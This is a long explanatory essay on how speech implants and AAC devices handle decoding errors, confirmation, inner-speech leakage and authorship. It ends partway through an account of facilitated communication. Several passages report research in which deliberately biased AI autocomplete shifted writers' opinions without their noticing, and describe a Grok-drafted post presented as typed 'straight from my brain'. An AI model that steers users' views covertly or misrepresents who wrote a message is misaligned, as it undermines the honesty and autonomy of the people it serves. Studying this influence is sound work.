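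Underlining doubtful words did not significantly improve people's ability to find errors in a study of ordinary dictation. In *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (2008), Vertanen and Kristensson asked 16 volunteers to dictate short paragraphs and then click on the errors. The volunteers found 92% of the errors that the software visibly underlined, compared with 81% of similar errors without underlining. But they found only 71% of the errors that it failed to underline, compared with 82% without underlining. They may have stopped checking words that weren't underlined. That drop was not statistically significant, but it would explain why underlining didn't help significantly overall.

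Speech recognisers have improved greatly since then, but their confidence scores still miss many errors. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) tested nine modern systems in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*. Even with the best threshold for each transcript, only about half of the flagged words were wrong, and about half of the errors went unflagged. They then asked 36 people to correct transcripts as the audio played. Participants removed 47% of the errors without highlighting, and 48% or 45%, depending on the threshold, when the flagged words were highlighted.

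These participants were correcting recordings of other people. An implant user knows what they meant to say, so underlining might be more useful to them, especially in a long message where a small mistake is easy to miss. But if users check words without an underline less carefully, they would be more likely to miss the high-confidence mistakes that Zhang and Liu describe. Researchers should test underlining with implant users before building it into a device, and count both the marked errors that users find and the unmarked ones they miss.

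Someone listening to the sentence in a synthetic voice can't see the underlining. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) notes that mistakes in synthetic speech are hard to hear when they involve short or similar-sounding words, which would include "can" and "can't". An implant could pause before a doubtful word or say it in a different tone, but a user might not want it to make them sound hesitant.

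The user's own reaction to the text could also provide warnings. Hou, Iacobacci and colleagues (2025) found in *Error encoding in human speech motor cortex* that neurons in the speech motor cortex respond when an implant user sees a mistake in the decoded text. Software could use this activity to identify the implant's mistakes with up to 86% accuracy. The activity also varied depending on whether the wrong word differed from the intended one in sound or in meaning.

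This signal is valuable because it doesn't depend on the probability the language model assigns to the sentence. But 86% accuracy would produce many false alarms if most words are right. Suppose 60 of every 1,000 words are wrong, and the detector is 86% accurate on both right and wrong words. It would catch about 52 of the mistakes but also flag about 132 correct words, so fewer than three in ten flagged words would be wrong. If the signal depends on the user noticing a mistake, it would also miss the ones the user overlooks.

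## How can the user check, correct or withhold the text?

No automatic warning is reliable yet, so the main check on a decoded sentence is the user reading it. How well that works depends on how easily the user can correct a mistake or withhold a sentence. Peracha and colleagues spent 22 months designing an interface for this with T15.

### From an attempt to an approved sentence

T15 operates the interface with his eyes. A tracker below the monitor follows his gaze, and he presses a button by looking at it for half a second to a second. The buttons are large and round, and the software pulls the gaze pointer towards the centre of the nearest one. He can also move a cursor with brain signals, but he uses that only for his personal computer.

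When the user starts trying to speak, the system detects the attempt and shows the words as it decodes them. He ends the sentence by selecting "Done" or by waiting six seconds. He then rates the text, and the people with him can also use the rating to judge how far to trust it. The system reads a sentence aloud only if he selects the button for that. He can instead have it typed into a message or document, or do neither, but anyone who can see the monitor can still read it.

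If the decoder keeps getting a word wrong, the user can switch to a spelling mode and attempt the letters one at a time, or type on a gaze-controlled keyboard, which he also uses to enter passwords. A history screen lets him replay any of his last five sentences. A horn button lets him call for attention without using the decoder. Privacy mode puts a red border around the screen and stops the system from saving data, but the decoder keeps running and the words still appear.

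Since day 563 after the surgery, a care partner has also been able to press the on-screen buttons with an ordinary mouse. This helps when the eye tracker loses its calibration, but it means a rating or correction could come from someone other than T15. Any record of what he approved would need to show which device was used for each selection.

### What a correction costs

At first, T15 had to repeat the whole sentence if any word was wrong, which proved impractical. Peracha and colleagues then built three versions of a correction screen:

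| Correction screen | Average time per sentence | Marked fully correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative sentences only | 19 seconds | 40% |
| Alternative sentences and words, on separate screens | 34 seconds | 41% |
| Both on one screen, with word insertion, deletion and typing | 62 seconds | 59% |

Even with the last version, he spent about a minute on each sentence and still left a mistake in roughly four out of ten.

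The alternative sentences come from the decoder's list of candidates. The alternative words come from ModernBERT, a language model that predicts a word from the text around it, so they are likely to fit the sentence. That is little help if the system has replaced an unusual word with an ordinary one. Typing the word gave the best results. T15 marked 76% of sentences as fully correct when he typed the word, compared with 65% when he added words, deleted them or asked for new suggestions.

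Successful corrections took roughly twice as long as saying the sentence. Choosing a whole sentence took 18 seconds on average, for sentences averaging 9 words that T15 would normally say in about 10 seconds. Editing individual words took an average of 46 seconds, for sentences averaging 18 words that T15 would normally say in about 19 seconds.

T15 was still positive about the system. In surveys he rated his independence while using it at 4 or 5 out of 5, and he commented that he "can do it all by myself" once a care partner has set it up. He had worked closely with the researchers who surveyed him, which may have made his answers more favorable, but his hours of use also suggest that he valued the system.

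### Why a near-miss gets through

Peracha and colleagues say that T15 may leave a mistake in place to save time, and that a conversation often doesn't need an exact sentence. He left about 62,000 sentences with at least one mistake. At the average time for a successful correction, fixing them all would have taken another 750 hours, or about an hour and 40 minutes on every day he used the system.

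Fatigue probably makes correcting the text harder. Card and colleagues found that it affected accuracy, so a tired user is likely to have more mistakes to fix and less energy to fix them. T15 had already switched to silent speech, which was less tiring but harder to decode.

This evidence is indirect. Card and colleagues did not study fatigue systematically, and nobody seems to have measured whether a tired implant user approves more wrong sentences. Researchers could easily test this with a copy task, where they know the correct text. A user could rate sentences in the morning and again late in the evening, and the researchers could count the wrong sentences the user marked "correct".

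### Control over when, what and how

T15's interface follows much of the earlier advice from a group in California, some of whose members build speech implants. In *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023) define agency as the ability to compose and send messages that carry out one's intentions. They argue that this requires control over when the system decodes speech, what it decodes and how it expresses the result.

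To control when decoding happens, they recommend a separate detector that starts the decoder only when the user is trying to speak. In the 2021 study with a 50-word vocabulary, the detector identified 98% of attempts. They also prefer decoding signals for sounds and mouth movements rather than meaning, because the brain also represents meaning when a person doesn't want to communicate, such as while watching a silent film.

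The "how" covers the choice between text and voice, the tone of the voice, and the user's own settings. Sankaran and colleagues suggest letting users decide how much weight the language model gets and how closely it adapts to their habits. The first setting would let users control α in the scoring rule. The features listed for T15 include no such setting.

They don't think that agency requires a weaker language model, as long as the model brings the text closer to what the user meant. They are more cautious about a model that finishes sentences, since it gains speed by choosing some of the words for the user. Their reasoning holds for averages, but a model can improve most sentences and still change the meaning of an important one. For that case, they recommend a highly reliable signal, preferably not speech, with which the user can open menus, stop the decoder or approve an important message.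 The signal could be an attempted hand movement or a glance at a button.

### Checking first or speaking at once

Approval takes time even when the text is right. T15's current decoder takes a median of 1.2 seconds to finalize the text after a sentence of fewer than 20 words. Selecting "Done", a rating and the voice button by gaze adds another 1.5 to 3 seconds. Listeners therefore wait about three or four seconds between the end of his attempt to speak and the start of the voice, and in a group, someone else may be talking by then.

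Direct voice synthesis removes that wait, so the user can interrupt or hesitate as other speakers do. But listeners hear each mistake when the user does. Sankaran and colleagues point out that this leaves no time to correct the output, and that the user may have to produce another phrase to fix the mistake.

People who speak naturally also correct themselves when they misspeak, and it usually works. It works less well if the decoder also gets the correction wrong, or if the listener has already acted on what they heard. A sensible system would let the same user chat with a streaming voice and approve text before sending it to a doctor or an employer. Sankaran and colleagues likewise want users to choose the balance between speed and accuracy to suit the situation.

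Decoding words the user never meant to say is also more serious with a streaming voice, because anyone nearby hears them immediately, whereas text can stay on a screen.

### Can an implant pick up inner speech?

Sankaran and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that private thoughts would appear in the brain regions that control speech movements. Two years later, Kunz and colleagues found that some inner speech does appear there (*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*). Their four participants were T12, T15, T16 and T17. T16 was a woman who had a brainstem stroke about 19 years before she joined the trial.

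The participants tried to say, imagined saying, heard and silently read seven short words. The word could be identified from T12's recordings 98% of the time when she tried to say it and 73% when she imagined saying it, compared with 14% by chance. Imagining a word generally produced a similar but weaker pattern of brain activity than trying to say it.

The researchers then decoded imagined sentences live. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rate was 14% for T15, 24% for T12 and 33% for T16. With 125,000 words, the rates for T15 and T16 were between 26% and 54%. For T15, that is much worse than with attempted speech, but all three participants preferred inner speech because it took less effort and was less conspicuous.

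In those tests, the participants were trying to communicate. Kunz and colleagues also tested whether an implant could pick up inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce, using tasks that people often do by talking to themselves. T12 memorised a row of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. While she waited to move, a decoder could identify each arrow's direction from activity in her speech motor cortex better than chance. It could not do so when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she memorised a drawing of the same kind of path, so the signal was probably not a plan for moving her hand.

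T15 and T16 counted coloured shapes in a grid. The numbers decoded from their brain activity rose as the count went on, although the software could choose only number words. In another test, they either thought about verbal prompts, such as a favourite film quotation, or tried to clear their minds. The decoder produced an average of 22 words from T15 for the verbal prompts and about 6 when he tried to clear his mind. The averages for T16 were 9 and 5.

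Most of this text was gibberish, and the researchers did not publish it, partly because they could not tell whether it reflected what the participants had been thinking. The words produced while someone was clearing their mind may have been stray thoughts, or the language model may have assembled them from noise. In either case, the user would have to disown them.

The thinking test used a decoder trained on inner speech, but ordinary implants may also pick up inner speech. A decoder trained only on attempted speech did better than chance on imagined sentences in all three participants who took that test. However, Kunz and colleagues note that earlier work on an attempted-speech system had shown high specificity without special training. Nobody decoded a complete, intelligible private thought, so the present risk is mostly that stray words will be decoded.

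### A decoder that ignores thoughts, and a password

Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. One relies on a difference between trying to say a word and only imagining it (inner speech). Trying to speak shifts the average activity in the motor cortex, whatever the word is. This "motor-intent" signal was present even in T17, who can move only his eyes. They trained a decoder on both kinds of speech and labelled all the inner speech as silence. It decoded attempted speech about as well as before and rarely produced anything from inner speech. They tested this only on recordings, so nobody knows yet how well it works live.

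The other safeguard is for implants designed to decode inner speech. The system stays locked until the user imagines saying a password, "chittychittybangbang" in the test. T12 imagined 40 sentences with the password and the same 40 without it, and the system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials.

The real failure rate could be several times higher or lower, because 80 trials is a small number. The test was also easier than daily life, because half the sentences began with the password and the researchers had trained the language model to match. Someone using the system at home might think for hours without wanting to unlock it. The password controls only whether decoding starts, so a stray thought halfway through a sentence could still end up in the text.

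### When the same signal must approve the message

T15 can reject a bad sentence with his eyes, even if some of his electrodes have failed, but people in complete locked-in syndrome can't use their eyes this way. Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024), in *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*, note that the paralysis can prevent others from detecting that the person is conscious. A person in this state may be able to approve a message only through the same brain signal that produced it.

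Suppose the system asks, "Is this what you meant?" and decodes a "yes". The strength of that answer as evidence is a ratio:

strength of a "yes" = P("yes" decoded | message right) ÷ P("yes" decoded | message wrong)

For an eye signal that is correct 95% of the time, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers is 95 to 5, or 19. For a brain signal that has drifted until the answers are random, the ratio is 1, and a "yes" gives no evidence that the text is right. If one decoder produces both the text and the approval, they tend to fail together, because the same drift garbles both. Yes-or-no accuracy measured only when the signal is stable will not reveal this problem.

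Asking twice helps only if the errors are independent. If each answer is 87% accurate, one decoded "yes" is about 6.7 times as likely when the user means yes as when they mean no, and two in a row are about 45 times as likely. If the decoder is stuck on "yes", ten "yes" answers in a row are equally likely whichever the user means.

For confirming the text, a decoded hand squeeze would be somewhat better than a decoded spoken "yes" because it uses a different pattern of brain activity, but a failed electrode array could affect both. Even a faint, slow muscle twitch would be worth keeping as a check if the person could control it reliably.

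### The retracted claim of 2017

In 2017 Ujwal Chaudhary, Niels Birbaumer and colleagues reported that four completely locked-in people had answered yes-or-no questions using a system that measured changes in blood oxygen in the brain with near-infrared light. They reported that the system classified answers in real time with more than 70% accuracy. To the families, this seemed to restore contact with their relatives.

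Spüler reanalysed the published data in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state* (2019) and found no significant difference between "yes" and "no". His classifier was right 49.4% of the time and did not beat chance on any of the 42 days.

Spüler traced the original statistical result to the order of averaging. The researchers had averaged over questions and sessions first, which removed most of the natural variation in the answers. The remaining variation was between 20 measurement channels that recorded nearly the same thing, so tiny differences looked significant. To test this, he shuffled the "yes" and "no" labels at random, and the original method still found a significant difference in all ten shuffles. He did not have all the data or every setting of the original classifier, so he could not explain the reported live accuracy.

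In *Thought-based interaction* (2019), a commentary on the dispute, Scherer warned that confirmation bias can make researchers too optimistic about new evidence. The risk is especially high here because everyone at the bedside hopes for an answer and the patient cannot contradict them.

Spüler had also raised the matter with the authorities. The German Research Foundation (DFG), which had funded the work, found misconduct by Birbaumer and Chaudhary. According to the DFG's *Scientific Misconduct* (2019), they had claimed to film all the examinations but had not, had given a false impression of how detailed their data were, and had left out a lot of data without making this clear. The DFG barred Birbaumer from applying for its grants for five years and Chaudhary for three.

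The journal withdrew the paper. Its *Retraction* (2019) records that the authors declined to sign it, stood by their data and conclusions, and said the investigators' reports contained errors. The journal also retracted their reply to Spüler. Birbaumer sued the DFG, and they settled in 2022. Under the terms published by the DFG (2022), his sanctions ended early, both sides kept their opinions, and the court made no final finding on the alleged misconduct.

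Neither the DFG nor the journal ruled on whether the method worked. The scientific case against it is Spüler's reanalysis, which is statistically strong but doesn't explain the live results.

### The spelling implant of 2022

*Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) is a later study that also involved Chaudhary and Birbaumer but used a different method. It describes a man with ALS who used eye movements to consent to the surgery while he still could. By the time surgeons placed two 64-electrode arrays in his motor cortex in March 2019, neither his family nor an eye-movement system could reliably read his answers.

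For nearly three months, researchers asked a completely paralysed man to attempt or imagine movements, but they found no usable signal. They then converted the firing rate of a few neurons into a tone and played it to him. He learned to raise the pitch for "yes" and lower it for "no". The speller read out groups of letters and then single letters, and he accepted or rejected each one. *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* explains that he had to make each choice twice, once to select and once to confirm. Both answers came from the same signal, so confirming protected him against slips but not against a signal that had stopped following his intentions.

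In the practice sessions just before spelling, he matched the target tone in 86.6% of trials. On the first three days with the speller, he correctly copied his own name, his son's and his wife's. He later wrote about one character a minute. He asked to wear socks but no shirt at night, and he asked for a head massage and a beer through his feeding tube.

In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, one referee praised the study but objected that the results section described only the successful days. The revised paper reports that the participant used the speller on 107 days and produced intelligible text on 44. On another 28 days, the researchers did not try the speller because he had not done well enough in practice. In their reply to the referees, they conceded that good practice scores did not predict intelligible spelling well.

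The other referee wanted an objective error rate in place of a three-way rating of intelligibility. The published paper kept the rating, which three of its authors assigned. Nobody could have calculated an error rate for the user's free messages, but the researchers could have measured one by giving him more words to copy. The same referee asked why the speller relied on one or two channels out of 128. Chaudhary and colleagues answer that most of the others showed no useful response, and that they feared the user might lose the control he had gained if they changed the method.

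They also accept that there is no agreed definition of complete locked-in syndrome. His eye signals for "yes" and "no" still differed when averaged over tens of trials, but the difference was not reliable from one session to the next. A more sensitive measurement might have found some voluntary movement.

This is much better evidence than the 2017 claim. Random answers could be correct on a few yes-or-no questions, but they would almost never spell "kein shirt aber socken" ("no shirt but socks"). The mistakes were also easier to see than in a speech implant's text. When he asked for beer, the speller produced "und jetwzt ein bier", with a stray "w" in the German word for "now", and nothing rewrote it as a fluent sentence.

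It is less certain that every message was what he meant. His family or an experimenter interpreted misspelt phrases, and he had no separate signal to tell them they were wrong. A stronger check would have been to play him a word through earphones, so that nobody else in the room heard it, and ask him to spell it. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, later reported that the signal from his implant had become less reliable, for unknown reasons.

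## Whose words are they when the model writes part of the message?

The man who spelled out "kein shirt aber socken" chose every letter himself. T15 tries to say every word, and a language model helps decide which words those were. Other systems need much less from the user, sometimes only a choice between finished replies.

### Four kinds of help

The lightest kind of help is choosing between words that sound alike, such as "there" and "they're", as T15's text decoder does. He has already chosen his words before the model runs, so it can get his sentence wrong but can't change what he was trying to say.

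Completion systems offer the rest of a word or sentence. *ChatBCI* (Hong, Wang and Najafizadeh, 2024) describes one that uses EEG. The user looks at one key in a grid of 40 while the rows and columns flash. When that key flashes, the brain produces a P300, a small voltage peak about 300 milliseconds later, which the software uses to identify the key. Ten of the keys show words suggested by GPT-3.5, which change after every selection. After "I would", for example, they might include "like" and "want".

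Seven people tested ChatBCI. When they copied a sentence they had composed beforehand, the suggestions cut the number of selections by 53% compared with spelling every letter. When they used the suggestions to make up a sentence as they went, the reduction was 81%. Some of the extra reduction presumably came from participants saying whatever the suggestions made easy. But they had been told to use the suggestions, so the test can't show how much the suggestions would change what people say when they are free to ignore them.

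Expansion systems turn a short input into a full sentence. KWickChat generates replies from a few keywords, and another system expands abbreviations for people who type with their eyes (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025, *I, Robot?*).

Some systems write whole messages, and the user only picks one. Bradford Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, was the third person to receive an implant from Neuralink. The implant moves a computer cursor and does not decode speech. Tangermann reports in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* that Smith used Grok, a chatbot from another of Elon Musk's companies, to draft answers to questions on X. One answer included the words "typing this straight from my brain". Smith later explained, "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft."

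That was probably closer to expansion, since he said he had given Grok some text to work from. On another occasion, a friend wanted ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses. Smith picked a generated option that told the friend, in Smith's cloned voice, to get her a bouquet of carrots. He called it a creative and funny idea, so he may have thought of the joke as someone else's.

Here is an invented case. A man's daughter asks if he will come to lunch on Sunday, and he would rather not.

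| Kind of help | What he enters | What the model might produce | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between similar sounds | An attempt at "I can't come on Sunday" | "I can come on Sunday" | A decoding error reverses the answer |
| Completion | "I would" | "love", then "to come" | The easy sentence is the opposite of the one he had in mind |
| Expansion | "Sunday tired no" | "I'm so sorry, I'm too tired to come on Sunday" | He never apologised |
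| Composing replies | A choice from a list | "I'd love to!", "What time?", "Shall I bring anything?" | The list has no way to refuse |

Decoding errors matter less towards the bottom of the table, because someone who picks a reply from a list usually gets the reply they picked. But picking one of four replies conveys only as much information as answering two yes-or-no questions, however long the reply is, and the model supplies the rest.

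### Controlling words and owning them

*Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* (Maslen and Rainey, 2020) distinguishes control from ownership, which usually go together in natural speech. Control is the user's power to start and stop the device and shape what it produces. Ownership is whether the content represents the user.

A device could decode an unwanted, intrusive thought word for word, and the user could rightly disown it. People also accept words they did not produce as their own, as when they say "you took the words out of my mouth" to someone who has put their view better than they could.

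Maslen and Rainey argue that speakers often have only "hazy intentions", which makes it hard to check whether the output matches what the user intended. Someone may know that they want to object and find the words while talking, so there is no finished sentence to compare with the output. This is a bigger problem for systems that write sentences from keywords, because a user who enters three keywords may never have had an exact sentence in mind. T15 has already chosen each word by the time he attempts it, so the decoder is either right or wrong.

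The same haziness makes control over the process more important for speech than for movement. Speakers usually care how a sentence makes its point, while a person in a brain-controlled wheelchair may not care which route it takes across the room.

Their test for ownership imagines the user reflecting on a sentence while knowing that the device influenced it. She owns the sentence if at least one of these is true:

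- she would endorse it as fitting her character, meaning the values, desires and beliefs she has held over time
- she could give other reasons for endorsing it, which allows for a change of mind.

A phrase the device predicted from a user's old messages can count as her own, because it may be enough that she has written and endorsed similar things before. Whether she is responsible for it is a separate question. A user who knows that the device sometimes makes mistakes may be responsible for letting it speak, but still not deserve blame for a particular insult it produces.

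The test is too generous for some purposes. Suppose a decoder turns noise into "I love my wife" while the user's mind is elsewhere. He would endorse the sentence, so under the test he owns it, even though he didn't say it. Sentences from a model trained on someone's past messages will also tend to meet the first condition, because its developers built it to sound like that person. If a sentence is out of character, the user has to give reasons for it through the same slow device. Maslen and Rainey accept that checking a person's wishes before an important decision may require a higher standard than their definition.

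They were also imagining a device that speaks continuously, with no draft. They contrast it with a text message, where the writer sees the words and must still press "send". T15's home system shows him a draft and has a button for the voice, so he has more control than the user they imagined.

### Is it still speech?

Rainey (2023), in *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices*, later argued that getting good at using a device can itself weaken ownership. In his example, a user wants to say "That's some seriously strong espresso" but settles for "What a powerful little coffee" because the device handles "s" sounds badly. Another user might find that the device produces "Let us know what you think" most clearly if he imagines saying the nonsense phrase "Lettuce no watch youth ink".

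If a decoder picks up only the vowels of a sentence, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the hat was on the cat" look identical, and a language model will choose the more common one. A user may learn to accept such predictions because correcting them is tiring. He might then endorse the output as the best available, even though he would have said something else with a working voice.

Rainey concludes that synthetic speech is a new practice modelled on speech, not a continuation of it. Listeners should therefore give its users more latitude when interpreting what was said.

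The examples are hypothetical, and the difference looks more like one of degree. People who stammer often avoid difficult words, and people speaking a second language say what they can, but nobody thinks they have stopped speaking. The advice to listeners is sound on tone and phrasing, since it is wiser not to take offence if a decoded sentence seems curt. But charity can backfire with facts, because a listener who silently corrects an odd sentence may get it wrong, so it is safer to ask the user.

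### Is endorsement enough?

On one view, a message belongs to the user if they understand and endorse it. Executives sign letters that assistants drafted, politicians read out speeches that other people wrote, and the public holds them responsible for the words. Smith's statement that he is responsible for the content fits this view. Fairness also supports this view, since a disabled person would not have to meet a stricter standard than a politician.

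The opposing view is that the origin of the words also matters, because a suggestion can change the user's opinion before they check the suggestion against it. Maslen and Rainey themselves acknowledge that, because people partly find out what they think by hearing what they say, a device could introduce an idea that the user experiences as their own. Refusing a suggestion is also harder for some people than for others. A politician can send back a draft in seconds, while a ChatBCI user who rejects every suggestion has to spell out the message at several seconds a letter.

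If a model's suggestions change users' opinions, a user's endorsement of the message partly reflects how persuasive the suggestions were. Researchers have tested whether suggestions change opinions, but in people who can type and speak.

### What the suggestion experiments found

AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes an early large experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about social media, some alone and others with an assistant that favoured one side. Those with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as those who wrote alone.

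In March 2026 a team including Mor Naaman of Cornell University published two more experiments. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that more than 2,500 people in total, recruited online, wrote short essays on issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Some wrote alone, and others received autocomplete suggestions that the researchers had deliberately biased. Afterwards everyone rated their position from 1 to 5.

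People who saw the suggestions, including those who accepted none, ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than people who didn't see them. About three quarters of those who had AI help called it "reasonable and balanced". According to Scientific American, people's attitudes still shifted when the researchers told them, before or after writing, that the AI was biased.

One suggestion argued that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment. It appeared as the end of the participant's own sentence, and most participants didn't notice a slant. A defender of endorsement can reply that this is ordinary persuasion, since a reader convinced by the same argument in a newspaper would still hold the resulting view as their own. But newspaper readers know that they are reading somebody else's argument.

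In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's suggestions affect people as they write. They interviewed 19 American and British adults while replaying each person's writing session, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. The suggestions typically appeared after a two-second pause, often before the writer had finished working out what to say. Writers then switched from thinking of ideas to judging whether they agreed with the suggested one. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

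Topics in the suggestions were much more likely to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had directly accepted. Some of that overlap would probably occur anyway, because the model bases its suggestions on what the writer has already typed.

The effect may be stronger in people who communicate through slow devices. ChatBCI's fastest reported speed is 8.53 characters a minute, or about seven seconds a character, and its suggestions are on the screen throughout. A user has far more time to read them than an ordinary typist and saves more effort by accepting one. But the effect may also be weaker, because the researchers deliberately biased their assistants and chose policy questions on which many people's views are loosely held. A user who writes "I'm cold" is not expressing a loosely held opinion.

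None of this applies when the model only chooses between similar-sounding words, because the user commits to a sentence before seeing any text. For the other kinds of help, the user's endorsement is still a way to decide who is responsible for a message, so Smith can be held to his posts. But the experiments undermine endorsement as evidence of what someone thought before the suggestions appeared. That hardly matters for a bouquet of carrots, but it matters a great deal if a family asks whether someone wants to move into a nursing home and software writes the possible answers.

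Naaman uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the original idea was his. An implant user could likewise try to say the main point first, then ask for help with the wording.

### Three months with a personalised model

The closest evidence from someone who depends on a device comes from Tobias Weinberg, a researcher who has used AAC full-time for over a decade. In conversation, he types messages in large letters in a phone app and shows people the screen. He and his colleagues saved seven months of his messages, trained a version of GPT-4.1-mini on them, and added it to the app. The model's instructions included "Do not introduce new ideas".

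Over three months he accepted the app's suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, or about 2%. In 114 of those he accepted every suggested word. He rated his control over how the app represented his voice 3.94 out of 5 on average. When he was at an airport and late for a flight, he rejected all 130 suggestions.

Even so, the model influenced him. While describing a study, he accepted the ending "and later analyzed the themes in the responses". It was accurate, but he had not originally intended to say it. He noticed that the suggestions made conversations follow familiar patterns and vocabulary. Once, on the subway, he put off answering a new acquaintance until his phone had a signal, because he knew the model's suggestions described his research well.

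His case probably understates how much suggestions influence other users. He typed about 31 words a minute without suggestions, so he lost little time by ignoring them. He was also looking for signs of influence, unlike the participants in the larger experiments.

The training data was also biased, because it made Weinberg seem politer than he is. He swore less and avoided certain jokes because he knew the app was recording him. The team then removed another 269 messages with a filter for offensive language, partly because he didn't trust a model to swear on his behalf. If software used a model trained on this data to judge whether a sentence was in character, it might treat his usual jokes as errors.

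### What AAC users want

Weinberg and colleagues cite figures showing that AAC users typically compose 12 to 18 words a minute, about a tenth of the speed of ordinary speech, so the conversation has moved on by the time a joke is ready. In Weinberg's earlier research, some AAC users were willing to give up a degree of authorship to get a remark in on time, while others worried that the result would not be authentic.

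Users also want to sound like themselves. Weinberg was pleased when the model switched between English and Argentine Spanish as he did, and in one such exchange he typed only 8 of the 25 words. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) counts it as a distortion when AI help systematically changes how readers see a writer or the writer's views. Even if a user approves every word of a message, its style could make them come across as a different person.

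In *Ethical issues raised by incorporating personalized language models*, Klein, Kinsella and colleagues interviewed 15 and surveyed 51 people with neurodegenerative diseases, who may need this technology later. The participants considered imagined cases in which a communication implant learns someone's personal words and phrases. Their experience of illness shaped what they wanted. They also cared about privacy and about whether a personalised model would help or harm their relationships.

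Zisk and Niemeijer (2025), in *Let's Look Before We Leap*, expect generated text to help mainly people who read well and find typing physically hard, because it replaces the effort of writing with that of checking. Both work for AssistiveWare, a company that makes AAC software. Someone who is still learning to read may be unable to tell if a generated sentence is right, so their approval is much weaker evidence of what they meant. Griffiths and colleagues, who have also compared such aids with facilitated communication, warn that a model could displace the work a user and a listener do together to build a message.

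### When doubt silences people

AAC users also want others to believe that their words are their own. A friend told Weinberg that since he got the new app, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me". The friend had this doubt about every message, although the model had contributed to about one in 50. But people reading over his shoulder sometimes mistook the model's suggestions for his own words, even when he had not accepted them.

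Zisk and Niemeijer distinguish actual inauthenticity, when a model writes something the user didn't mean, from presumed inauthenticity, when people assume that the user isn't the source of the message. AAC users faced that assumption long before language models. Each model error now seems to confirm it, so the same mistake harms them more than it would anyone else. Weinberg and colleagues cite other research that found AAC users were wary of seeming lazy or inauthentic if they used generated replies, so some may avoid a tool that would help them.

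Tangermann asks whether Musk, who controls Neuralink, X and the company that makes Grok, could be influencing Smith's answers, and adds that the line is difficult to draw because Smith is nonverbal. Tangermann offers no evidence of this. Smith would struggle to rebut the suggestion, because anyone who doubts his messages can also doubt his denial. Few of the hundreds of millions of people who now draft text with AI have to prove that they meant it.

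Such doubt could also spread from generated replies to speech implants, which work quite differently. *The ethics of speech ownership in the context of neural control*, a 2024 editorial, warns that misconceptions about ownership could jeopardise public acceptance of speech implants. A listener who has heard about Smith and Grok may assume that a chatbot also composes T15's sentences, even though he tries to say every word himself.

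Asking about one sentence ("did you mean Sunday?") does much less harm than being generally suspicious of the speaker. Devices could make such questions easier to answer by recording which words the user entered and which came from a suggestion. Weinberg's app already counted the suggested words he accepted in each message. Khajehnejad and colleagues list the provenance of decoded text among the field's ethical questions. The user should decide who sees the record, at least in ordinary conversation, because labeling every assisted sentence would subject disabled people to a check that almost nobody else has to pass.

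## What was facilitated communication, and how was it tested?

Most AAC users choose their own words, even when strangers suspect otherwise, but users of facilitated communication (FC) turned out not to. Helpers supported a person's hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder at a letterboard or keyboard. The messages were often long and articulate, and for several years many families, teachers and therapists believed that people with autism or severe intellectual disabilities were composing them.

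### From Melbourne to Syracuse

In the 1970s Rosemary Crossley, later FC's best-known advocate in Australia, met Anne McDonald at St Nicholas Hospital, a state institution in Melbourne. McDonald had cerebral palsy and could not walk, talk or feed herself. Her parents had placed her there when she was three, and at 16 she weighed 12 kilograms. With Crossley's support she began to produce messages, and she became known as a writer and campaigner. She eventually moved in with Crossley, and a 1984 film, *Annie's Coming Out*, told their story. Leaving the hospital was surely good for McDonald, whoever wrote the messages, and that may be part of why the story persuaded people.

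Douglas Biklen, an education professor at Syracuse University in New York State, introduced FC to the United States in articles published from 1990. It spread quickly because each trained helper could train others. At the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, three staff members learned the method through Syracuse in 1991 and taught it to others, until 21 people there had been trained. They were soon using it with 25 autistic clients.

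KFF Health News' *MAHA’s Treatments for Autism* explains the theory that severely autistic people had normal intelligence but couldn't control their bodies. On this view, a steadying hand helped them overcome a problem with movement. The theory wasn't absurd, since something similar is true of many people with ALS or a brainstem stroke. It also came with a moral instruction to "presume competence", which made asking for proof seem insulting.

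Parents had their own reasons to believe in FC. Elleseff (2026), a speech-language pathologist who opposes these methods, points out in *Whose Voice Is It?*, a guide for families, that many had spent years hearing what their child could not do. With FC, their child seemed to be writing about feelings and schoolwork.

### The picture test

A message-passing test checks who wrote a message by giving the client information that the helper doesn't have. In 1993 Douglas Wheeler, John Jacobson, Raymond Paglieri and Allen Schwartz published one of the first such tests in the United States, which they had run at O.D. Heck. They expected it to show that at least some of the messages were genuine.

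The researchers chose the 12 clients who were best at FC. According to *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a detailed account by critics of the method, nine of the 12 regularly typed full sentences or held long conversations with support. The nine helpers believed firmly in FC. The researchers let the clients get used to the room, kept the sessions short and took breaks when anyone seemed upset. The clients gave their consent through FC, but because nobody yet knew who was typing, the researchers also got permission from parents, guardians or a consent committee.

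The clients then had to name or describe pictures of everyday objects. The cup and key here are invented examples:

| Set-up | Client sees | Helper sees | What the answer "cup" would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support, helper unaware | Cup | No picture | The client can pass on a message through FC |
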